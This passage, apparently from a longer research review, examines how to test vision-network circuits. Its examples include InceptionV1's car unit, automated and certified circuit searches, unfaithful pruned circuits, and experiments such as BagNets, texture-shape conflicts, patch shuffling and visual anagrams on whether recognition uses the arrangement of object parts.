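Only one shuffle in 108 gives the constructed unit any activation for an upright car. In a trained network, shuffling changes the layout but also separates neighbouring weights, which are often similar. A wheel's activation usually covers several cells, so after a shuffle those cells may be multiplied by a mixture of positive and negative weights that largely cancel. A flip keeps neighbouring weights together, so a drop in the response is easier to interpret.

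Replacing weights with their mean can also silence a unit for a reason unrelated to layout. Both kernels in the example have a mean of 1/9, so the car's three active cells contribute only 1/3 in total, far too little to overcome the bias. A gradual version of the edit is more informative. With m_c as the kernel's mean and D_c as the part that varies with position, the experimenter can use

$$K_c^{(t)}(i,j) = m_c + t\,D_c(i,j)$$

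and lower t from 1 to 0. The constructed unit's total for an upright car is 1/3 + 17t/3 − 4, which reaches zero when t is about 0.65. A unit whose kernels have larger means, as the car-body kernel in InceptionV1 seems to, would lose its response more slowly.

### Applying the edits to trained units

The flip is easy to apply to mixed4c 447, the car unit in InceptionV1. The unit has a 5×5 kernel for each of 24 bottleneck channels, or 600 stored weights. The weights into the bottleneck are 1×1 and have no spatial layout, so flipping the 24 stored kernels also flips every expanded kernel from the 512 units of mixed4b. The edited network can run with all its ReLUs in place, so the test doesn't depend on the approximation behind the expanded weights.

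Flipping only the wheel kernel is harder, because the bottleneck channels mix wheels with other features. A researcher would have to estimate the wheel unit's contribution from the expanded weights and replace it while the network runs, which would bring back the approximation.

Flipping the kernels from left to right would be a useful control. It moves a similar number of weights but should have much less effect, because the published layout of the car is mainly vertical. If it weakened the unit as much as flipping the kernels from top to bottom, the cause would more likely be general disruption than the reversed layout of the car.

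Even with this control, flipping the whole unit doesn't isolate the effect of wheels and windows. The unit may also have positive weights for road below the car or sky above it, and the flip reverses those too. Testing the flipped unit on cars against a plain background would reduce this problem.

Olah and colleagues described the car unit from its weights but did not report a test of this kind. They planned to test the dog-head circuit by editing its weights, and Olah reported one result for that circuit in a talk the same year. Removing the detector for a right-facing head with a neck made the network misclassify animals facing right. The slide gives no accuracies, so it is unclear how large the effect was or how much it extended to animals facing left.

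If the effect was mainly limited to one direction, it supports the claim that the network has separate pathways, because removing a detector that ignored direction should have affected both directions. However, the experiment removed a whole unit, so it didn't test whether that unit needs the head on a particular side of the neck. Moving the weights within the unit's kernel would test that.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

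Rebuilding a circuit is demanding because the builders have to choose every weight, including those a diagram would omit. Olah explained in the same talk that the team had written a small Python program to fill in the weights of a network. The network had hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Early units detect edges, later ones combine these into lines and simple curves, and the curve detectors combine those.

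The team derived these weights from its understanding of the algorithm, without copying the trained weights or fitting to the trained units' responses. If that understanding had left out an essential step, the detectors should have failed. *Curve Circuits* reports that they approximately matched the trained units on drawn curves, which is good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient for detecting such curves.

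Drawn curves are a limited test, though, because photographs also vary in colour, texture and clutter. The hand-built detectors handle changes in colour and texture less well than the trained ones. Some of the smaller, unexplained weights may cause the difference.

Two networks can give the same responses through different algorithms, but a coincidental match is unlikely here because the algorithm came from reading the trained weights. The reconstruction doesn't cover everything the layer represents about curves, however. Gorton (2024) later found more curve features spread across several units.

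A partial reconstruction of the car unit would be much easier than a full one. Researchers could keep the trained part detectors, replace the unit's 12,800 expanded weights with three handwritten 5×5 kernels, and compare the unit's activations on photographs before and after the change. A close match would suggest that the unexplained weights matter little for those images.

Testing whether layout matters would also require a version with each handwritten kernel replaced by its mean and the bias refitted. If that version matched the trained unit as well as the original handwritten one, the parts' positions would not help explain the unit's behavior on ordinary photographs.

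### Searching for circuits automatically

Examining a network by hand takes so long that researchers have tried to automate the search for circuits. Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues introduced an early, partly automated method for vision models in 2024. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) describes how the method multiplies activations by gradients to measure how strongly units interact, and produces one circuit from a few example images. By that description, the method connects whole units and doesn't score relative positions separately.

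Kwon and colleagues look for many small circuits in a single image. They start with channels whose activation for that image is in the top 1% across all images. They then set one of these channels to zero and measure how much the activation of each channel in the next layer drops. They add a connection to the circuit if the drop is unusually large and the two channels share enough of their most activating images. They repeat the search from each new channel until they find no more connections.

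One of the circuits found in ResNet50 represents the wheels of tanks, minibuses and moving vans. Kwon and colleagues tested their circuits by setting the circuits' channels to zero and recording the final score for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images.

| Channels set to zero | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Those in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
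| The same number outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |
| The same number chosen at random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |

Removing the circuits causes an average drop of 8.6, compared with 1.6 for removing an equal number of channels outside them, so the method finds channels that matter. This tests whether the circuits are necessary, but testing whether they are sufficient would require removing everything outside them.

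The method is also poorly suited to finding part layouts. It removes whole channels, so a connection from wheels to cars doesn't include the wheels' positions. It sets negative scores to zero, so the circuits contain no inhibitory connections, including any that penalise wheels above windows. The requirement for shared images could exclude a wheel detector from a car circuit if the detector's strongest activations came from bicycles.

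### Circuits that outperform the whole network

In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) tried to find the smallest circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. They scored connections by their contribution to a category's output and removed those with the lowest scores. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's result on their measure of accuracy.

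Circuits reached their best results with a median of 13.3% of the connections, at a median of 188% of the unpruned level. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network needs inhibition to settle competition between pathways, and that pruning removes some of this interference. They do not specify in their abstract whether a connection is a whole kernel or a single position within it.

A similar pattern appears in Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, a study of how much a circuit depends on the images used to find it. Their method repeats an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the images, with each image having a 60% chance of being left out. It keeps a channel only if the search selects it in clearly more than 95% of the runs. They prove that a decision to include or exclude a component then stays the same for up to r changes to the image set, where

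$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Here τ is the required level of agreement and p_del is the chance of leaving out an image. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, r is 1, so adding, removing or replacing any single image can't change the decision. This guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

To test whether each circuit was sufficient, Anani and colleagues set all channels outside it to zero at each block of ResNet-101. For 100 categories, they measured the circuit's accuracy on images of its own category and reported the best result across circuit sizes. ImageNet-C contains artificially degraded images, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because classifiers tend to get them wrong.

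| Images | Full network | Circuit from an ordinary search | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The best certified circuits for ImageNet kept 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary search. Anani and colleagues argue that certification removes misleading cues. For example, the channels it left out of the digital watch circuit responded mostly to things that often appear with watches, such as hands and wrists.

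These accuracies are hard to interpret as evidence of faithfulness. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits score 94% and the full network scores 7%, so the circuits must be right and the network wrong on at least 87% of the images. The circuits satisfy the one-sided definition of faithfulness but do not reproduce the network's behaviour. Testing each circuit only on its own category makes this problem worse, because a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles.

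Pruning could produce such a circuit by keeping only one of two channels that cancel each other out. Suppose one channel adds 5 to the crocodile score for every image and another subtracts 5. If the search keeps only the first, the resulting circuit favours crocodiles for every image, although it contains no information about them. Testing the circuit on other categories as well would reveal the mistake.

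Certification doesn't solve this either, because a search can make the same mistake on every subset. If nearly every photograph of a car includes a road, the search may consistently select a road channel too. Certification guarantees only that the selection is stable. It doesn't test part layout, since each selected channel keeps its kernels whole.

### Tracing connections in vision transformers

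Żukowska and colleagues search for circuits of connections between the attention heads and MLPs of vision transformers. For each category, they use 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly, each paired with a copy in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. They go through the connections one by one, replacing what each carries for the original photograph with what it carries for the copy. They keep the replacement if the category's score hardly changes.

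This is a form of resampling ablation in which the other image shows the same scene without the object. It keeps most activations close to their usual range, and because both images have the same background, the circuit is less likely to include background cues. In a transformer trained on category labels, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections had nearly perfect accuracy on their own categories. Circuits from the strongest earlier method needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy.

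The method doesn't test the positions of parts, because each connection carries information for all image patches. The paired images are also unsuitable, because removing a car removes its wheels, its windows and their arrangement all at once. Testing layout would require pairs of images with the same parts in different positions, and a search that treats patches separately.

Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether circuits could predict the effect of an intervention. Writing a misleading word on an image can make CLIP choose the category the word names. They found circuits for this attack and suppressed the activity associated with the text. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. This is stronger evidence than high accuracy on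 a single category, because the intervention changed a particular behaviour and left most others intact.

### Compensation by other units

An ablation can have little effect because another part of the network carries the same information. Żukowska and colleagues searched for the same category's circuit with different samples of images. The overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 75% to 89% of their connections.

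They attribute the differences to redundancy. If two connections are interchangeable, the search can remove either but must then keep the other, so small differences between samples could determine which one it keeps. Unstable scores could also contribute. Removing the two connections separately and then together would help to distinguish these explanations, because if the connections are redundant, removing both should have a much larger effect than removing either one.

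Inhibition allows another kind of compensation. In the simplified dog-head circuit, evidence of 3 for a left-facing head and 1 for a right-facing head gives a final activation of 2, entirely through the left-facing pathway. Removing the left-facing evidence still leaves an activation of 1, because that evidence no longer inhibits the right-facing pathway. Recording both pathways during the ablation would show that the remaining activation comes from the right-facing one.

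### Readable but unfaithful circuits

The clearest examples of misleading circuits come from language models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* examines a 2025 method by Gao and colleagues, who trained language models with very few non-zero weights and pruned them to find small circuits for particular tasks. The circuits were easy to read, but several tests suggested that they didn't match how the original models worked.

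One test used a nonsensical task. After a sentence opening such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "when" for female names and "is" for male names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the sensible version needed a smaller circuit, but the experiment shows that pruning can create a behaviour that the original model had no reason to learn.

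Zero ablation usually gave circuits with fewer nodes than mean ablation, which needed about 100 nodes for choosing the pronoun. In a comment on the post, another researcher reported generally finding the opposite. The smallest circuit is therefore not necessarily the most accurate explanation, and a circuit's size means little unless we know which type of ablation was used to find it.

Some nodes changed their function after pruning. One node had positive activations for male names in the original model but negative activations for female names in the pruned model. If this happened in an image classifier, a wheel unit might start responding to other round objects because pruning had removed the inputs that inhibited it. The unit's label and its kernel to the car unit would stay the same, but the kernel would now also multiply the unit's responses to those objects. A simple check would be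 to compare each unit's activation maps before and after pruning.

Normalisation can also make a small circuit look more capable than it is. Transformers rescale their activations before later steps, so removing most of them makes the rest larger. For example, if the evidence for the right answer has size 1 in a vector of length 10, rescaling the vector to length 1 leaves evidence of 0.1. If pruning halves the evidence but shortens the vector to length 1, the evidence after rescaling is 0.5, five times as strong. When the post's author fixed the scaling at its original values, pruning needed much larger circuits for the same performance.

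Another commenter proposed a harder test, in which an algorithm searches for the combination of removals outside the circuit that lowers the score most, instead of removing everything there. In the crocodile example, it could leave in the channel that subtracts 5. The score would then fall, showing that the circuit had depended on removing that channel. The commenter added that the algorithm should use the same removals for a whole batch of images, because otherwise it could also break faithful circuits by exploiting noise.

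A circuit can also work well on the images or sentences used to find it but fail on slightly different ones. In one experiment, sentences mentioned two people of opposite genders, and the correct pronoun referred to the first. A circuit could succeed, then, by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite the second person's. The original model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits that did well on the opposite-gender sentences, but many of these circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

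Pruning on ordinary photographs of cars could cause the same problem, since a circuit that ignores the arrangement of parts can label these photographs correctly too. Pruning could therefore remove a layout that the full network uses, and an accuracy test on similar photographs would not detect the loss.

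## Testing whether recognition depends on the arrangement of parts

A kernel can show that a car unit responds more strongly to windows above wheels, but the score for "sports car" also depends on many other units. If enough of them respond to wheels, windows and paint anywhere in the image, the network will still label a rearranged car correctly, even when its car unit is inactive. Measuring how much the final decision depends on arrangement therefore requires changing the image while keeping the weights fixed. Early tests of this kind, from 2018 and 2019, suggested that the decision depends very little on arrangement.

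### Classifying photographs from small patches

One way to find out whether photographs can be classified without arrangement is to build a network that cannot use it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, replaced most of the 3×3 kernels in ResNet-50 with 1×1 kernels, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from only a small square of the image. They built three versions, called BagNets, with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. A BagNet computes a feature vector f(p) for each square p and multiplies it by a weight vector w_c for each category c. The category's score is the average over all N squares:

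$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(p)$$

This average stays the same if the squares change places. As Brendel and Bethge point out, an image of five separate wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

With 17-pixel squares, the network's five best guesses included the right category for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33-pixel squares, the figure was 87.6%. The squares that most influenced the network to recognise a tench, a kind of fish, largely showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera.

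A square can still include some of the arrangement of parts. By the earlier estimate for a saloon car, the windows are about 40 pixels above the wheels if the car fills the width of the photograph, and about 20 pixels above them if it fills half. A 33-pixel square can contain both in the smaller car but not in the larger one. The results with 9- and 17-pixel squares are therefore better evidence that a network can classify many photographs without using the arrangement of parts.

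To test whether ordinary networks depend on arrangement, Brendel and Bethge turned photographs into textures that preserved the Gram matrices of a network's activations but not the positions of its features. People found the textures very hard to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The texture method does not work with ResNet or DenseNet architectures, so it could not show whether they are equally tolerant of rearrangement.

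Another test compared the effect of masking several pieces of an image together with the effects of masking them separately. If δ_i masks piece i, and the pieces are far enough apart that no square contains two of them, a BagNet's score satisfies

$$S(x) - S\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[S(x) - S(x + \delta_i)\big]$$

In a network that adds up a separate score for each part, if masking the window lowers the total by 2 points and masking the wheel lowers it by 3, masking both lowers it by 5. If a network gave 5 points only when both parts were present, either mask alone would remove all 5, so the separate losses would add up to 10 while the joint loss was still 5. VGG-16 was close to additive for pieces more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks were less additive, so the comparison to a bag of patches fits VGG-16 best.

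### Silhouettes, outlines and conflicting textures

Silhouettes remove almost everything except an object's shape. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reported that networks trained on photographs became sensitive to small variations in shape and could account for many human judgements of shape. The networks classified silhouettes with about 40% accuracy, according to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*.

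Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, proposed that the networks used local pieces of contour but not the shape as a whole. When they filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture, shape seemed to play some role for man-made objects but little or none for animals. The networks recognised some plain silhouettes but could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings.

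To test this, they took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and scrambled the positions of the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. A companion experiment disrupted the local features instead. They concluded from both experiments that the networks seemed to have no access to global shape. However, a silhouette may fail to activate part detectors trained on photographs. For example, a black disc lacks the tyre, spokes and shadow of a photographed wheel. If the wheel detector doesn't respond to the disc, the car unit's kernel has no wheel activation to multiply, so moving the disc doesn't test the kernel's layout.

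Style transfer, which gives one image the texture of another, avoids some of this problem because its pictures look more natural. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used it to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's, 31.2% of GoogLeNet's, 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 17.2% of VGG-16's. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the closest of these to the network with the car unit.

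Training strongly affected this preference. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained ResNet-50 on the resulting images. The network's share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81%. The new images were much harder to classify from small patches. A BagNet with 9-pixel squares found the right category within five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of the stylised ones, even after training on them. ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0%, respectively.

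A network that favours texture may still use the arrangement of parts. For man-made objects, many of the "texture" images showed repeated copies of the same object, such as bottles. A network that labels a chair-shaped region filled with bottles as "bottle" may have recognised the shape of the individual bottles. Elephant skin has no such arrangement of parts, so the images of animals are easier to interpret.

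In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed the result on several grounds. The transferred textures also contained colours and fragments of contour. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole image received far more evidence of texture than of shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have encouraged them to choose by shape.

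Independent evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background and retested 86 networks. The networks made substantially more shape choices even though their weights had not changed, and the increase was about as large as the one from training on stylised images. At least part of the original preference for texture therefore came from how much of the picture the texture covered.

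### Cutting photographs into patches and shuffling them

Burgert and colleagues measured how much recognition relies on shape and texture by removing one kind of information at a time. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3×3 grid to disrupt what they call global shape and a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while preserving most edges. The test used 800 photographs from 16 broad categories, and 20 people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

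| Viewer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| MobileNetV3, convolutional | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2, convolutional | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| ViT, transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP, transformer trained with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

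The fine shuffle impaired recognition by the conventionally trained ResNet-50 much more than smoothing did, which is good evidence against the idea that the network relies mainly on texture. But the result doesn't establish how much more it relies on shape, because the two changes were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while similar smoothing left about 52% of the texture.

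They also reveal less about the arrangement of parts than the words "global" and "local" suggest. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse shuffle and 37 in the fine one. A saloon car that fills the photograph has wheels about 32 pixels across. If the grid falls at random relative to the car, each wheel has roughly a one-in-three chance of staying whole in the coarse shuffle and a 2% chance in the fine one. The fine shuffle therefore cuts up most of the wheels as well as moving them, and a network could fail because its wheel detectors had stopped responding.

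The coarse shuffle leaves more parts intact, but it also preserves some of their arrangement. A window centre and a wheel centre 40 pixels below it fall in the same row of pieces about 47% of the time. The top and bottom rows of the car unit's 5×5 kernels are 64 pixels apart, so all 25 kernel positions can fit inside one piece. A car unit that fires only when windows are above wheels could therefore still fire within a piece after the shuffle.

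ResNet-50's 83% is weak evidence that it ignores layout. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after shuffling, and they know where a car's wheels belong. A snout or a wheel can be enough to name an object when there are only 16 categories to choose from, such as "dog" and "car". Shuffling tests whether a viewer needs the original arrangement, and a viewer who doesn't need it for these photographs might still use it for others.

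There is little reason to think that transformers in general capture arrangement better than convolutional networks. ViT, a transformer, scored much like the convolutional ConvNeXtV2 and the ResNet-50 with modern training. Changing only the training raised ResNet-50's result on the fine shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%. Burgert and colleagues caution that some modern training methods already include images with pieces missing, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar damage.

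### The same patches in two arrangements

Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which only the arrangement of parts distinguishes the answers. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that show one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. The test has 72 image pairs covering nine kinds of animal, and a network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly.

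Two independent random guesses would both be right 1 time in 81. A classifier that counted intact patches and ignored their order would never get a pair right, because it would give the same answer for both images.

| Network | Pairs with both animals right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 4 | 5.5% |
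| ResNet-50, convolutional | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, transformer trained on category labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, transformer trained without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, transformer trained with text | 56 | 77.8% |

The BagNets do not score exactly zero because their squares can straddle the seams between patches, where the two images differ. Their low scores suggest that the networks gain little from these seams.

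The transformer trained with labels beat ResNet-50 by only five pairs, but the transformer trained with text beat the label-trained one by 39. These two transformers have similar accuracy on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of how well a network can use arrangement. The best networks, which approached the human score, were all transformers trained without labels or with text. All the networks trained with text were transformers, so the experiment cannot show whether a convolutional network would gain as much from the same training.

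Training on stylised images greatly increased the share of shape choices but barely improved the anagram scores. A network can thus learn to prefer outlines to textures without becoming much better at using the arrangement of an object's pieces. Across the 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

To investigate what produced the high scores, Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2, one layer at a time, so that each image patch could exchange information only with patches at most one or two steps away. Doing this in the middle layers greatly reduced the anagram score. Blocking only the nearby exchanges made little difference. The label-trained transformer depended less on distant exchanges.

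Convolutional networks have no attention to restrict, so the comparison across architectures used the similarity between a layer's activations for different pairs of images. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with text, two pictures of wolves made from different patches produced more similar activations than a wolf and an elephant made from the same patches. In ResNet-50, images made from the same patches produced the most similar activations in every layer, and pictures of the same animal gained only a slight advantage at the end.

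This is the best evidence here that ResNet-50 makes little use of global arrangement, but it doesn't settle the question for car units. All nine categories are animals, and the images are computer-generated paintings, which may be less familiar to a network trained only on ImageNet. If a network named each painting correctly 41% of the time, independently of the other in the pair, it would get both right about 17% of the time, as ResNet-50 did. The patches also aren't parts in the usual sense, because a patch that looks like an ear in one arrangement may look like a foot in the other. The test can therefore change which part detectors respond as well as where they respond.

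### A vehicle classifier with an explicit part layout

Another approach is to build the arrangement of parts into a classifier and see what it adds. Caduff, Zahn and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Part-Based Vehicle Classifier with Spatial Awareness*, did this for roadside cameras, using 4,779 images in 19 categories such as car, van and articulated truck. A trained detector first finds 16 kinds of part, including wheels, vehicle fronts and types of load. In their earlier version, a decision tree used which parts were present and a few hand-designed measurements, such as the distance between axles. The new version scores the position of every detected part.

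For each combination k of a part and a vehicle category, such as the wheels of an articulated truck, they estimated the part's usual positions μ_j and the spread around each one, Σ_j, from training images. A part detected at position x_i then receives the location score

$$L_i^k = \max_j \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x_i-\mu_j)^{\top}(4\Sigma_j)^{-1}(x_i-\mu_j)\Big)$$

The score is 1 at a usual position and falls towards 0 with distance. In one dimension, it is 0.88 at one standard deviation, 0.61 at two and 0.14 at four. The factor of 4 makes the score more tolerant than the measured spread, and Caduff and colleagues found that this helped training. They then combine all detections of the part:

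$$P_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i s_i\,L_i^k$$

Here s_i is the detector's confidence and n_k is the number of such parts the vehicle should have. A linear classifier with positive or negative weights turns the 69 values of P_k into category scores. The location score works much like the anchors and position penalties of a deformable part model. It also resembles a kernel with a broad peak, except that people decided in advance which parts and positions to represent.

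On ordinary detections, the position scores made almost no difference. Accuracy was 98.6% with them, compared with 98.5% for the decision tree and 98.3% for a conventional convolutional network. The scores helped when Caduff and colleagues lowered the part detector's confidence threshold, which let through many false detections.

| Detection threshold | Decision tree | Position-based, original confidences | Position-based, confidences raised to at least 0.5 |
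|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| 0.001 | 92.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

With the original confidences, a false detection with a confidence of 0.001 adds almost nothing to P_k, wherever it is. The last column is a better test of layout because false detections there have at least half of full confidence. Even so, accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the tree.

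Layout probably explains some of the improvement, since a wheel falsely detected on a truck's roof gets a low location score. But the new version also replaced the tree with a classifier that combines all the evidence, whereas one wrong decision in the tree can send a vehicle down the wrong branch. The tree also already used some positions, such as the spacing of the wheels. Running the new classifier with every location score set to 1 would separate the effect of layout from that of the new classifier.

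Caduff and colleagues' task was also easier than general classification, because they transformed the images so that all vehicles appeared from the side at a common scale. InceptionV1 has to recognise cars at many sizes and angles, so fixed expected positions would help less.

### Why a layout in one unit may not affect the label

Suppose a network gives "sports car" a score of 10 for a photograph. The car unit contributes 4 points, and detectors for wheels, windows and paint contribute the other 6, wherever in the image they respond. The next-best category scores 5. If rearranging the parts switches off the car unit completely, the score for "sports car" drops to 6, but the label stays the same. A test that records only accuracy would show no effect, even though the unit had stopped responding and the score had dropped by 40%.

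The anagrams make a contribution from the arrangement easier to see because their patches supply local evidence for two categories. If the patches give 6 points each to "wolf" and "elephant", and the correct arrangement adds 4, the arrangement decides both images. If the patches give 7 points to "wolf" and 2 to "elephant", the "elephant" score for the elephant image reaches only 6. The network then classifies both images as "wolf" and fails the pair, even though some of its units encode the layout correctly. ResNet-50 could therefore score low and still have units that encode layouts, if their influence on the final scores is usually too small to outweigh the local evidence.

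InceptionV1 has several ways for jumbled parts to affect a category score:

- A strong response to wheels can make up for misplaced windows, as in the constructed car unit.
- If a shuffle leaves half of the car unit's activation intact in scattered pieces of the image, average pooling passes on half the original value, wherever those pieces end up.
- Information about the parts can bypass the unit altogether. Olah and colleagues found such direct routes beside the two pathways for dog heads, for example.

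Training is unlikely to remove these routes if they help the network classify ordinary photographs. It may still produce a unit that responds to the complete arrangement, because such a unit can help distinguish cars from other objects with similar parts. But if the evidence left after rearranging the parts is usually enough for the right label, the label will change mainly when another category scores almost as high.

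### Measuring the car unit and the category score together

Testing the unit and the network's classification together would show how much the arrangement encoded in the unit's weights affects the classification. A researcher would take photographs of cars and move the wheels above the windows without rotating or resizing either. For each original and altered image, they would record the responses of the wheel and window detectors, the whole activation map of mixed4c 447, and the scores for all the car categories. The part detectors must still respond about as strongly in the new positions.

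Cutting out and moving a wheel also creates artificial edges. A good control would be to swap the front and rear wheels, which creates similar edges but leaves wheels below windows. The effect of the arrangement is then the difference between the two altered images. The possible results have different implications:

| Car unit | Score for cars | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The decision may use the unit's layout, or both may depend on something else that changed |
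| Falls | Barely changes | The unit encodes the layout, but other evidence supports the decision |
| Barely changes | Falls | Other units carry the information about arrangement |
| Barely changes | Barely changes | Neither depends much on this arrangement |

When both fall, a resampling ablation can test whether the unit is responsible. For the original photograph x, the replacement is the car unit's activation map U(x′) from the rearranged image x′. The share of the drop in the score that this reproduces is

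$$\frac{S(x) - S\big(x;\,U \leftarrow U(x')\big)}{S(x) - S(x')}$$

Suppose the score is 10 for the original image and 6 for the rearranged one. If replacing the car unit's map in the original with its map from the rearranged image lowers the score to 8.5, the unit accounts for 1.5 of the 4 points lost, or about 38%. Putting the original map into the rearranged image gives a second estimate. The two estimates can differ because later layers may require both the car unit's response and the part evidence, or because either alone may be enough.

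The result would also help distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector", a difference that Olah and colleagues say people struggle to express. A detector for car paint should respond about equally before and after the wheels move, while a unit that combines parts in the expected layout should respond less after the move.

Each existing experiment covers part of this test. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues do not report how the car unit responds to rearranged cars. Brendel and Bethge, Geirhos and colleagues, and Burgert and colleagues altered images and measured the networks' outputs, but did not record the responses of an identified whole-object unit. Doshi and colleagues came closest by recording both the final answers and the activations of whole layers for the same patches in different arrangements. However, their comparison adds together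 all the units in a layer, so it could miss a few units that respond strongly to the arrangement if many others do not.
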